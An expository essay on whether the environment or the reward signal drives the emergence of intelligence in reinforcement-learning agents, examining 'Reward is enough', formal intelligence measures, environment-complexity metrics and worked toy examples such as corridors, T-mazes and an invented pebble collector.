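# Does a complex environment or the reward signal drive the emergence of intelligence in learning agents?

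## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that some rule assigns to what happens. Programs that learn this way have mastered Go, chess and many Atari video games, and they have also learned abilities that their designers never wrote into the reward. A Go program rewarded only for winning learned openings, tactics and how to balance influence and territory. One can credit such abilities to the reward the program pursued or to the environment in which it pursued that reward.

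*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the pursuit of reward accounts for intelligence in general. Near the end, it adds that in a world as complex as ours, even an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may need intelligence. If so, the emergence of intelligence depends mostly on the environment and rather little on the choice of reward, although the title emphasizes reward.

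### A robot in a corridor

A small example can introduce the terms. A robot is in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, each a different colour. It starts on square 3. At every step, it sees the colour of the square it is on and then rolls one square left or right. If it rolls into an end wall, it stays where it is. It earns 1 point for each step that ends on square 5, and the run lasts ten steps.

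The *agent* is the part that decides, here the robot's control program. The colour is its *observation*, the roll is its *action* and the point is its *reward*. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. "Always roll right" is a policy. It brings the robot to square 5 on the second step and keeps it there, for a total reward, or *return*, of 9 points. Researchers often discount later rewards. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the return for the same run is about 5.5.

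In symbols, the agent picks $A_t = \alpha(H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the whole history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and the environment produces the next observation, $O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ stands for chance. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-maker as the agent. Its body, its senses and every other creature belong to the environment, which is an unusual division for anyone used to thinking about animals. The agent also has limited memory and must act in real time, so the environment keeps changing while it decides, as when a lion gets closer while the agent works out whether to run.

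### Intelligence as reaching goals

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Silver and colleagues start from that phrase. A better-known formal version makes the plural explicit, with many goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, define the *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ as

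$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, capped so that no single environment dominates the sum. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. Simple environments therefore count for more, in keeping with Occam's razor. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so a practical test would need a substitute. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* had put the definition into words a year earlier: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

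Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence in terms of rewards, an idea they took from animal testing. A tester cannot explain a task to a rat and can only feed it when it does the task correctly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that the score then combines the ability to solve the task with the ability to work out what the task is.

Universal intelligence averages an agent's performance over infinitely many environments. Silver and colleagues depart from this tradition on one point, holding that a single environment and a single reward can be enough for general intelligence, provided that the environment is rich enough to present the agent with a great variety of problems over its lifetime. An animal, for example, meets a new tree, an injury, a drought and a rival in one continuous life rather than in a series of labelled tests, and it has to cope with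 each to keep eating.

### The hypothesis

Silver and colleagues propose that we can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as a means to a single end, "the maximisation of reward". On this view, an animal sees, remembers and plans because these abilities bring it more reward than it would get without them.

Two examples illustrate how a reward can require abilities it doesn't specify, such as memory and language. The first is a squirrel, whose behaviour one can describe as keeping hunger low. In a real wood, that takes perception to tell good nuts from bad ones, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places and memory to find them again. Because other animals steal nuts, the squirrel also needs some skill at bluffing about where they are. The second is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, judged, for example, by occasional human inspection.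 The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to predict messes, and persuade young children to make less mess.

"Reward is Enough" contrasts this with the usual approach in AI research, which gave each ability its own objective, such as object recognition for vision or parsing for language. The paper argues that a single goal explains why an ability exists. An animal near a river distinguishes crocodiles from logs because a mistake can be fatal, whereas training a classifier on labelled pictures doesn't explain why the distinction matters. A single goal also removes the problem of fitting separately built abilities together.

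"Reward is Enough" also sets aside a weaker claim that is almost trivially true, that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance with a point for each grammatical sentence. Its hypothesis is that abilities arise without being rewarded specifically, under any one of many possible rewards. The squirrel could maximise survival time or reproductive success, or minimise pain, and the robot could maximise a healthy-eating index or its user's approval. The prediction is that perception, movement and manipulation would still emerge in each case, and that they would also emerge if the habitat, body or climate changed.

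These are thought experiments, and the article reports no new data. Its best real example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which received a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, it learned skills suited to that game. When the same algorithm was trained on chess with the same kind of reward, it learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces instead. This favours the environment as the driver, because the abilities changed with the game while the form of the reward stayed the same. However, the article describes these examples as far narrower than anything an animal faces.

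The hypothesis risks becoming true by definition. In an October interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If intelligence is simply skill at getting reward, then it is trivially true that maximising reward takes intelligence. The hypothesis could be false only in what it claims about the associated abilities. Whether pursuing a simple reward requires language, imitation, or an understanding of other minds depends on facts about the world and the reward.

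### The older reward hypothesis

Sutton had earlier proposed a different idea with a similar name, the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. That hypothesis is about what rewards can express, while *Reward is enough* is about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing a reward. *Reward is enough* warns in a footnote against confusing the two.

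Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the older hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as an order of preference over histories, that is, over sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between such histories. They then prove that a reward attached to single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces the order if and only if it obeys five axioms. Four come from classical decision theory:

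- Completeness: for any two prospects, the order ranks one above the other or declares them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one.

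The fifth axiom is about time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that is at most 1 and depends only on that step. This factor is the discount.

Some goals that people care about fail these conditions. A person may be unable to rank justice and mercy, which is different from finding them equally good, and this violates completeness. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expressing a goal as a reward therefore requires rejecting incomparability and incommensurability. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) responds directly to Silver and colleagues, objecting to rewards that consist of one number.

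Neither hypothesis implies the other, though. Even if some human goals can't be written as a single number, a squirrel or a pebble collector could still become intelligent by pursuing a goal that can. And even if every goal can be written that way, most might be so easy to reach that no agent pursuing them would need to learn much.

### Pebbles, and who gets the credit

*Reward is enough* closes with answers to questions that the authors say they often hear. Under the heading "Which reward signal?" they respond to the suspicion that only a carefully built reward could produce general intelligence. Their counter-example is a reward of +1 each time the agent collects a round pebble. To do this really well, they write, an agent may need to classify and handle pebbles, find its way to pebble beaches, store what it collects and understand how waves and tides move pebbles. It may also need to persuade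 people to help, use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them, or build a corporation that does. Such a reward is *innocuous*, meaning that it is simple, does not specify any ability, and was not designed to produce one.

"Reward is enough" argues that natural environments are so complex that even a simple reward may demand intelligence. Throughout, the article explains each ability by some feature of the environment, while the reward remains food, safety or the avoidance of pain. A gazelle born among lions needs to know how to flee before it has had any chance to learn. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and all those possible lives require far more knowledge than one brain can hold, so each person has to learn the part that applies. Social intelligence follows if the environment contains animals or people whose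 behavior is worth anticipating.

Silver and colleagues credit reward in their title but the environment in their argument. The two positions can be partly reconciled. An agent needs *some* reward, because without one it has no basis for preferring one action to another. But if nearly every reward would lead to similar abilities, then differences in reward explain little about which agents become intelligent. Slides for a 2025 McGill University course, also titled *Reward is Enough*, use a more balanced slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough". They describe the natural world as rich enough, and most environments in reinforcement-learning research as definitely not.

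Under the heading "Which environment?", "Reward is enough" says that friends, foes, teachers, tools and libraries shape what an agent ends up able to do, but that the emergence of intelligence in some form "is not predicated upon their specifics". Its evidence is the human brain, which develops differently under different experiences but acquires sophisticated abilities whatever the culture or schooling. Taken with the pebble passage, this seems to make intelligence independent of both the particular reward and the particular environment.

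Separating an environment's richness from its details resolves this difficulty. Among rich environments, the details may determine which abilities appear, but not whether any appear. Nothing in the passage suggests that intelligence would emerge in a poor environment, such as an empty room or a short corridor. The human example cannot test the difference between rich and poor environments, because comparing cultures varies the details while holding richness nearly constant. Every culture exists on the same planet, among other people, and every child is born with a human body and a brain that evolution has already shaped.

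### Splitting the environment from the reward

A further obstacle is that the formal definitions make reward part of the environment. Silver and colleagues define reward as a special observation that comes from a reward signal in the environment. Legg and Hutter's environment, $\mu$, likewise generates both observations and rewards. On either definition, changing the reward changes the environment, so one cannot ask which matters more.

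The question makes sense only if the environment is defined separately from the reward. From here on, "environment" means the *dynamics* and everything that goes with them: what the agent can observe, its body, and the other agents. It excludes the *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to what happens. Bowling and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They state goals as preferences over histories, with no reference to the environment, and the environment limits which histories are possible. The distinction also applies when the reward depends on people. If an agent is rewarded according to a kitchen inspector's verdict, the inspector is part of the environment, and the rule that turns the verdict into a number is the reward function.

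If we add a door between squares 4 and 5 of the corridor that unlocks only after the robot has visited square 1, the best policy is to go left first, return, pass through the door on the sixth step and collect 5 points. This policy needs memory, because the floor of square 3 looks the same before and after the trip. A policy that responds only to the colour of the floor beneath the robot, and never chooses at random, collects nothing. The *demand* for an ability is the difference in return between the best policy overall and the best policy that lacks that ability. Excluding policies that choose at random, the demand for memory is 5 points with the door and was zero without it.

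If the door stays in place but the reward is for square 1 instead of square 5, "always roll left" earns 9 points and the task again requires no memory. If every step earns a point regardless of position, every policy earns 10 in any corridor. The need for memory in the earlier version with the door therefore came from the combination of door and reward. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, a possibility that the question "environment or reward?" tends to hide. Silver and colleagues in effect expect such interactions to fade as the world gets richer, because hardly any goal is easy to reach in a world like ours.

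### Four premises

Silver and colleagues argue in prose and do not number their steps. Laid out in order, the case for the environment comes to this:

1. Rich environments demand many abilities. In a world like ours, a policy without perception, memory, planning or some grasp of other agents earns much less than the best policy does.
2. They do so under most rewards, even innocuous ones such as a point per pebble.
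3. The demand works through shared sub-goals. Food, clean kitchens and pebbles are different ends, but knowledge, mobility, tools and other people's help are useful for all of them, so that different rewards call for similar abilities.
4. A capable learner will find what the environment demands.

"Reward is enough" states the first premise in almost these words. It is more cautious about the second, saying that the emergence of intelligence "may be quite robust" to the reward and that an innocuous reward "may" demand it. The word "most" would require some way of counting or weighting rewards, which the paper doesn't give. The third premise is mainly implicit. The paper comes closest to stating it when it says that a long and varied life requires an animal to forage, fight and flee, whatever its overall reward, and that an artificial agent whose only goal is battery life or survival might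 need an equally wide range of sub-goals. It asserts that different rewards lead to similar abilities without showing which sub-goals the rewards have in common.

"Reward is enough" presents the fourth premise as a separate conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. It offers no guarantee about how much experience this would take. According to the paper, how quickly and how far agents learn depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, and one can construct environments in which learning fails. Sutton made the distinction more sharply in the AIhub interview, saying that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". The first three premises concern the best policy that exists, so all three could be true even if no learner ever found it.

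### What Silver and Sutton have argued since

Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, returned to the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained mainly on human text are approaching the limits of what humans already know, and that the next gains will come from agents that learn by interacting with the world over long periods. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

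Silver and Sutton restate the old claim more cautiously, in a single paragraph. They write that "there is an argument" that a single reward, pursued very effectively, may be enough for broadly capable intelligence, since a simple goal in a complex environment often requires a wide variety of skills. In the next paragraph, they add that an agent with one fixed reward does not seem like something people could steer towards whatever they want. They therefore suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network, which takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a number. A user who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, while one who wants to learn Spanish might get a reward based on exam results. Feedback from the user then corrects the function over time. This is consistent with the pebble passage, because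 an agent could become equally capable under many rewards and still use its capability for very different purposes.

Another part of the essay is harder to reconcile with it. Silver and Sutton distinguish *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world, from rewards based on a person's judgement of the action beforehand. The reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from people who have eaten the cake, but not if it comes from an expert who has only read the recipe. They argue that the expert's kind of reward limits the agent, because it cannot discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. If so, the source of the reward limits how capable the agent can become, however rich its environment is. In 2021 Silver and Sutton had counted human feedback among the many acceptable kinds of reward without mentioning such a limit, and in 2025 they still accept it when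 people report on consequences they have experienced.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). *The Shape of the Ask*, by rustj, reports that he repeated his main point to WIRED in April 2026. He said that dependence on human data limits language models and that the next major advance will come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience.

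## What makes an environment complex, and what it demands

Testing the first premise, that rich environments demand many abilities, requires a way to tell rich environments from poor ones. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 environments by properties such as how many agents they contain and how much of their state an agent can see. Each of the properties that seem to measure complexity gives a badly wrong result for at least one environment.

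### Measures that go wrong

An environment with more distinct states does not necessarily demand more of an agent, although size is the most obvious measure of complexity. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, notes that researchers often use the size of a maze or its state space to approximate difficulty, which he considers ad hoc. If the robot's corridor had a million squares instead of five, "always roll right" would still be the best policy. The corridor with the locked door has at most ten states (five squares, and a door that is either locked or unlocked), but the robot needs memory there.

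The horizon, or how many steps ahead an action's consequences lie, also fails as a measure of complexity in the long corridor. The reward is half a million steps away, but the robot never has to think about any of them. Conversely, telling a crocodile from a log takes only one step but a lot of perception. Luo and colleagues also treat the horizon and the reward as part of the task, and define the environment only by its states, actions and transitions. In the experiments with language-model agents described later, researchers measure both quantities, as state richness and planning length.

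Description length, the $K$ in Legg and Hutter's formula, has a different problem because it can be high even when an environment demands little of an agent. An hour's recording of random static has no description much shorter than the recording itself, but an agent watching it doesn't have to do anything. Hernández-Orallo gives an example in which the agent must act. The environment shows a stream of random bits, and the agent earns reward by repeating each one. The correct sequence of actions is as incompressible as the bits, but a one-line policy of copying each bit produces it.

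Go is the opposite case, with rules that fit on a page and play that takes years to learn. A theorem seems to rule this out. Hernández-Orallo proves that the shortest best policy can't be much longer than the description of the environment, which for Go includes the opponent:

$$\min_{\pi\ \text{optimal}} K(\pi) \;\le\; K(\mu) + K(t) + c$$

Here $t$ is the length of the run and $c$ is a constant. The proof constructs a program that contains the environment's description, simulates every possible policy for $t$ steps, and keeps the one with the highest return. Perfect Go play therefore also has a short description, roughly "try everything and keep the best", but no computer could finish running it. Go is difficult because of this running time, which description length doesn't measure.

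Partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state, is also a poor measure of what an environment demands. Chess and Go show everything on the board, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, the best move depends only on the current position. By this measure the games would be undemanding, yet both are hard to play well. Conversely, a sealed box in the corner makes a room permanently partially observable, but an agent collecting pebbles outside the box doesn't need to know what is inside. Randomness is an unreliable measure too. A slot machine that pays out one time in ten, whatever the player does, is unpredictable, but every policy earns the same from it on average.

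There is a stronger case for variation from one episode to the next. In *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) drew on research into human evolution to argue that a constant world may favour innate behaviour, while a varying one may favour animals that switch between built-in behaviours according to what they observe. A world that changes noticeably between generations but slowly within a lifetime may favour learning. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, discussed later with evolution, is part of the same line of thought. Even so, the amount of variation can be misleading. If someone repaints the walls of a maze every night but leaves the exit where it was, an agent that ignores the paint loses nothing.

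Other agents can make an environment very hard, but counting them isn't a good way to measure how hard it is. Hernández-Orallo observes that the difficulty of a game depends on the rules and above all on the opponents. Beating a Go champion takes far more skill than beating someone who places stones at random, even though the board and the number of players are the same.

### Counting good policies

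Hernández-Orallo instead uses a rule of thumb based on policies, in which an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it and difficult otherwise. To apply this, he writes policies as short programs, estimates each program's complexity from its compressed length, runs them all, and examines how return is distributed over policies of different complexity.

Hernández-Orallo's test environments are rings of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, known as elementary cellular automata, and some produce intricate patterns. The agent sits on one cell, sees that cell and the two beside it, and can move or change the cell's value. Its reward rises with the number of 1s nearby. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions and tested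 them under four of the rules. The figures that follow come from the version in which he ran the programs one after another without resetting the ring.

One natural score is the complexity of the simplest program that achieves the best return. This turned out to be fragile. When he enlarged the sample to 9,500 programs, the score for rule 110 rose from 7 to 15, because the larger sample contained a somewhat better and much more complex program. He therefore asks how many programs one would have to draw for an even chance of finding a good one, if a program of complexity $K$ has a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, so that short programs come up more often. A program is good if its return $R$ satisfies

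$$R \;\ge\; R_{\text{mean}} + (1-\gamma)\,(R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{mean}})$$

where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. At $\gamma = 0$ only the best return will do. At $\gamma = 0.25$ any program that gets three quarters of the way from the average return to the best one is good enough. The difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws, so each extra unit doubles the search.

Two earlier studies ranked the same four rules by how hard their patterns are to compress, and both rated rule 164 the simplest. For agents, however, rule 164 was the hardest of the four at 25% tolerance, in both the small and the large sample. Hernández-Orallo concludes that "the emergence of complexity is a very different thing to the emergence of difficulty". Four rules are too few to establish how often complexity and difficulty diverge, but they do show that an agent's task can be hard in a simple environment.

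In another of Hernández-Orallo's results, changing only the reward made the best program much easier to find. Rewarding 0s more than 1s leaves the ring itself unchanged, but under rule 164 it reduced the draws needed for an even chance of finding the best program from about 450 to about two. Many programs leave that ring almost empty of 1s, and recovering from there is difficult. His environments, like Legg and Hutter's, include the reward, so his measure can't separate the reward's effect from that of the rest of the environment.

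The computation this method needs may also grow exponentially in richer settings. The method draws programs at random, whereas real learners improve on whatever already works. Its difficulty estimates can also be unstable. For rule 110 at 25% tolerance, the larger sample raised the estimate from 3.1 to 8.9.

*Policy Information Capacity* (2021) applies a similar idea to neural networks. The researcher gives a network random weights, runs it without any training, and measures how strongly the return depends on the weights. A strong dependence is supposed to mean an easy task. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested this measure and a closely related one on simulated robot arms that reach for a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and agents usually learn more easily from a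 gradual reward, which improves as the arm approaches the target, than from an all-or-nothing reward, which changes only at the target. Yet with 10,000 random networks, the two-joint arm scored as easier than the one-joint arm on the first measure, and the all-or-nothing reward scored as easier than the gradual one on the second. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that guessing weights at random works badly when good policies are rare.

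### Demand for a particular ability

A difficulty score does not identify which abilities an environment calls for, and the first premise is about abilities. For an environment, a reward function and an ability $a$, let

$$D(a) \;=\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{-a}} J(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\Pi$ is the set of all policies available to the agent, and $\Pi_{-a}$ is the subset of policies that lack the ability. The formula puts the demand from the corridor example into symbols to keep the argument exact, and it does not come from the literature. $D$ can't be negative, because every policy in $\Pi_{-a}$ also belongs to $\Pi$. If $D$ is zero, the environment and the reward together do not require the ability.

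*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability similarly for language-model agents, as performing one or more actions that are necessary for success on some subset of tasks. In customer service, for example, retrieving the right customer's record is a capability, because an agent can't cancel a flight or change a seat without it. A policy that lacks the capability always fails on those tasks, so if success earns 1 point and failure earns 0, $D$ is the best policy's success rate on them. $D$ also applies to abilities that are useful but not necessary, such as a memory that saves an agent from searching the same drawer twice.

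Kang and colleagues use their definition to find out what an agent is missing. A language model reads the records of successful and failed runs and marks each run in which a necessary capability was absent. They keep a capability if its absence accounts for at least 10% of failures and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Under a strict reading, a necessary capability could never be absent from a successful run, so in practice the method treats necessity as a matter of degree. Training one agent on exercises for the capabilities it lacked raised its pass rate on a customer-service benchmark from about 33% to 48%. This suggests that the gaps had been hurting its performance, although the result concerns only that agent, whereas $D$ compares the best possible policies.

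### Two small mazes

Memory is the easiest ability to analyze by hand. A robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, rolls up a stem one square wide, and turns left or right at the junction. Before each run, a coin toss decides which arm contains a pebble worth 1 point. The run ends when the robot reaches the end of either arm.

In the first maze, the robot can see the pebble from the junction. "Go up, then turn towards the pebble" earns 1 point every time and uses only what the robot sees at that moment. The best policy and the best policy without memory both earn 1, so

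$$D(\text{memory}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

In the second maze, the pebble is out of sight. A lamp at the starting square shines on the left or the right to mark the correct arm, but the robot can't see it from the junction. A robot that remembers which side was lit still earns 1 point. Without memory, the junction looks the same in both cases. If the robot turns left with probability $p$, it expects $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $p$ is. Therefore

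$$D(\text{memory}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two mazes have the same layout, the same coin toss and the same number of steps to the pebble. They differ only in where the robot can find out which way to turn.

Researchers used a maze of the second kind to test long-term recall as early as 2001, according to *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025). In that paper, Tao, Guo and colleagues propose an experimental counterpart to $D(\text{memory})$. They call an environment *memory improvable* if agents that see more of its state outperform agents that see less, with everything else roughly equal. In their version of Battleship, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, a second sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. The performance gap between the first two estimates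 how much memory can help, because the grid contains everything a perfect memory would supply. The gap between the first and the third would overstate the benefit, since memory can't reveal a ship that the agent has never hit.

Such gaps don't always show what a task demands. In a set of simulated movement tasks that hide some of the body's positions or velocities, Tao and colleagues found that agents with memory and partial information beat memoryless agents with full information more often than not. The best policy with full information can't do worse than the best policy with partial information, so this result must come from how the networks learned.

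### The agent's body and size

If the stem of the second maze is two lanes wide, the robot no longer needs memory. When the lamp shines on the left, the robot can move into the left lane, drive up, and turn left because it is in that lane. Its position records which side the lamp was on. The robot also wouldn't need memory if its camera could see the lamp from the junction. An environment's demands therefore depend on the agent's body and senses, which count as part of the environment here. Similarly, a squirrel that could smell every buried nut would have less need to remember where it had put them.

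The size of the agent also matters, and for some abilities the definition is of little use until one specifies that size. A program could play chess perfectly without planning by looking up its moves in a table that lists the best move for every position, so $D(\text{planning})$ is zero if $\Pi$ includes every conceivable policy. No real machine could store that table. If $\Pi$ includes only policies that fit within a given memory and computing time, the table is excluded and the demand for planning can be large. If the memory and computing time are very small, the demand falls to zero again, because no useful planner fits either.

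Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* holds that for many problems the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the optimal policy (Amii, 2023). *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that an agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than that environment, and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that such an agent should keep updating an approximate solution instead of settling on a fixed one. Limited capacity can thus create a need for learning even in a world whose rules never change. An agent with unlimited capacity could have the whole solution built in from the start, but a small agent may do better to learn the part of the world it is in and overwrite that knowledge when it moves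 on.

According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), one sign of a big world is that extra capacity always improves an agent's performance, however much capacity it already has. For example, each tenfold increase in capacity might halve the agent's shortfall in performance, no matter how many increases came before. On existing benchmarks for continual learning, by contrast, the gains from extra capacity die away.

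However, a more complex environment does not necessarily make a limited agent more capable. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker whose cognitive resources grow with the complexity of the environment. If the resources grow faster than the complexity, the best achievable loss shrinks towards zero. If they don't, the decision-maker ignores almost all the states the world might be in. This is a serious difficulty for the first premise, because the agent may not use the added complexity.

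Researchers disagree about whether the world will remain too big for agents to model fully. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis with the view that large models will approximate the function that produces reality ever more accurately. It adds that most people would accept the hypothesis for most real problems today.

### The ant on the beach

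Complex behavior in an environment doesn't necessarily mean that the environment demands a complex agent. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon describes an ant heading home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon argues that this complexity comes from the beach's surface, not from the ant. The ant has a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. A machine of the same size with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around what it cannot cross, might leave much the same track.

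Hernández-Orallo's bit-copying agent is an extreme case of this, since its one-line policy produces an incompressible sequence of actions. In his cellular automata, too, more complex action sequences were not associated with higher maximum returns.

Almost any creature walking home across the beach would take a winding path, but the beach demands planning only to the extent that planning would shorten the trip. Simon remarks that it is easy to trap the ant in deep detours because it looks only a short way ahead. If reward depends on getting home quickly, the time lost in those detours roughly measures the demand for planning. On a beach with few dead ends, that demand would be close to zero, however much the path winds.

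Simon offers this as an empirical hypothesis, then substitutes "man" for the ant and proposes that the apparent complexity of human behaviour is also largely a reflection of the environment. He limits the discussion to thinking, although he believes the hypothesis holds for the whole person, and he treats the information in a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. He concedes a lot with this second qualification, because most people would count knowledge of a language or a trade as part of someone's intelligence, and he makes the remaining mind simple partly by moving that knowledge outside it. The two-lane maze shows that the boundary between memory and environment is neither entirely arbitrary nor entirely fixed, since a position on the floor can replace a stored bit. Under the definitions used here, however, what an agent has stored in its memory is part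 of the agent, and learning to store it is one of the abilities to be explained.

### What survives of the first premise

Complex environments do not always demand many abilities, on any measure considered here. Two narrower claims are defensible. An environment demands memory when information that affects the return appears before it is useful and the agent's surroundings do not preserve it in between. It demands planning when acting on first appearances lowers the return and the agent is too small to store all the answers in advance.

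Nature contains many situations of both kinds. A squirrel's winter food is out of sight for months, and a path that looks direct may end at a river. But nobody has computed $D$ for a squirrel or a person, so the claim that our world demands *many* abilities depends on such examples rather than measurement. The claim also depends on the agent's goal.

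## Which simple rewards call for intelligence

The second premise is that an agent in a rich environment needs many abilities under most rewards, even innocuous ones. Its main support is the example of the pebble collector. Silver and colleagues list what this agent "may need", from finding beaches to building a corporation, but don't estimate how many pebbles each ability would add. A small invented world with numbers makes it easier to see which features of the reward their conclusion depends on.

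### A pebble collector with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An agent lives for 10,000 steps. Five beaches lie in a row, 200 steps apart, and each holds 300 pebbles. The agent starts on the first beach, gathers one pebble every 10 steps with its bare hands, and earns 1 point per pebble.

An agent that never leaves its beach picks up all 300 pebbles in 3,000 steps and earns nothing for the rest of its life. An agent that can navigate clears three beaches in 9,000 steps, spends 600 steps on three walks, and has 400 steps left for the fourth beach, so it ends with 940 pebbles. A third agent first spends 2,000 steps building a tool that gathers one pebble per step. It then gathers for 1,500 steps and walks for 800, so it has all 1,500 pebbles by step 4,300.

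Without the tool, the best return is 940, so the demand for toolmaking, meaning the return lost without it, is 560. An agent that can't leave its beach gets at most 300, with or without a tool, so the demand for navigation is 1,200. These two demands add up to 1,760, but the best agent beats the one that stays put by only 1,200. The sum is too high because the tool is useless without navigation, so the 560 points it adds require both abilities and are counted twice.

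The example shows that the reward requires two kinds of behaviour, but not that it requires intelligence. If the beaches are in the same places in every life, the best policy is a script of a few lines: build, gather, walk, repeat. The agent needs perception and learning only if something varies, such as where the beaches or the tool's materials are.

The table below shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

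| Change | Stays put | Navigates | Builds the tool first | Demand for navigation | Demand for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 940 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 560 |
| Reward stops at 100 pebbles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops at 100 pebbles in every 1,000 steps | 300 | 940 | 800 | 640 | 0 |
| Life lasts 2,000 steps | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reward loses 0.1% of its value for each step of delay | 95 | 99 | 82 | 4 | 0 |
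| First beach never runs out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| 1 point per step, whatever the agent does | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The endless beach changes the environment but keeps the reward the same. The agent never has a reason to leave, so navigation becomes useless, while the tool becomes far more valuable. The abilities that a pebble reward calls for therefore depend on the environment, even among worlds that all contain beaches and pebbles.

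### Limits on the reward

If the reward stops at 100 pebbles, all three agents reach the limit, so neither navigation nor the tool makes a difference. Navigation starts to matter when the limit is above 300 points, and the tool when it is above 940.

A low limit on reward doesn't always make a task easy. AlphaZero can earn at most 1 point per game, but it needs great skill to earn that point against a strong opponent. A task stops requiring an ability only when agents without that ability can also reach the limit.

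The squirrel's reward is also limited, since a squirrel can only be so full, but its hunger comes back. The row with 100 pebbles in every 1,000 steps represents this. Navigation matters again, because the first beach is empty after 3,000 steps. The tool still doesn't help, because bare hands can already gather 100 pebbles in 1,000 steps and the agent loses more pebbles by building the tool than the tool saves. Starting the tool later reduces the loss but never eliminates it.

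The environment can limit the total reward even if the reward function doesn't. In the original example, the toolmaker runs out of pebbles with 5,700 steps to go, so a better tool or a team of helpers wouldn't increase its total. Silver and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their collector quarry and shape new pebbles. If the toolmaker could make one pebble every 10 steps in the time left, it would add 570 and finish with 2,070, so it would have a reason to quarry.

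### The horizon

In a life of 2,000 steps, the toolmaker finishes its tool just as its life ends. If $T$ is the length of the life, making the tool becomes worthwhile when $T - 2{,}000 = T/10$, or at about 2,220 steps.

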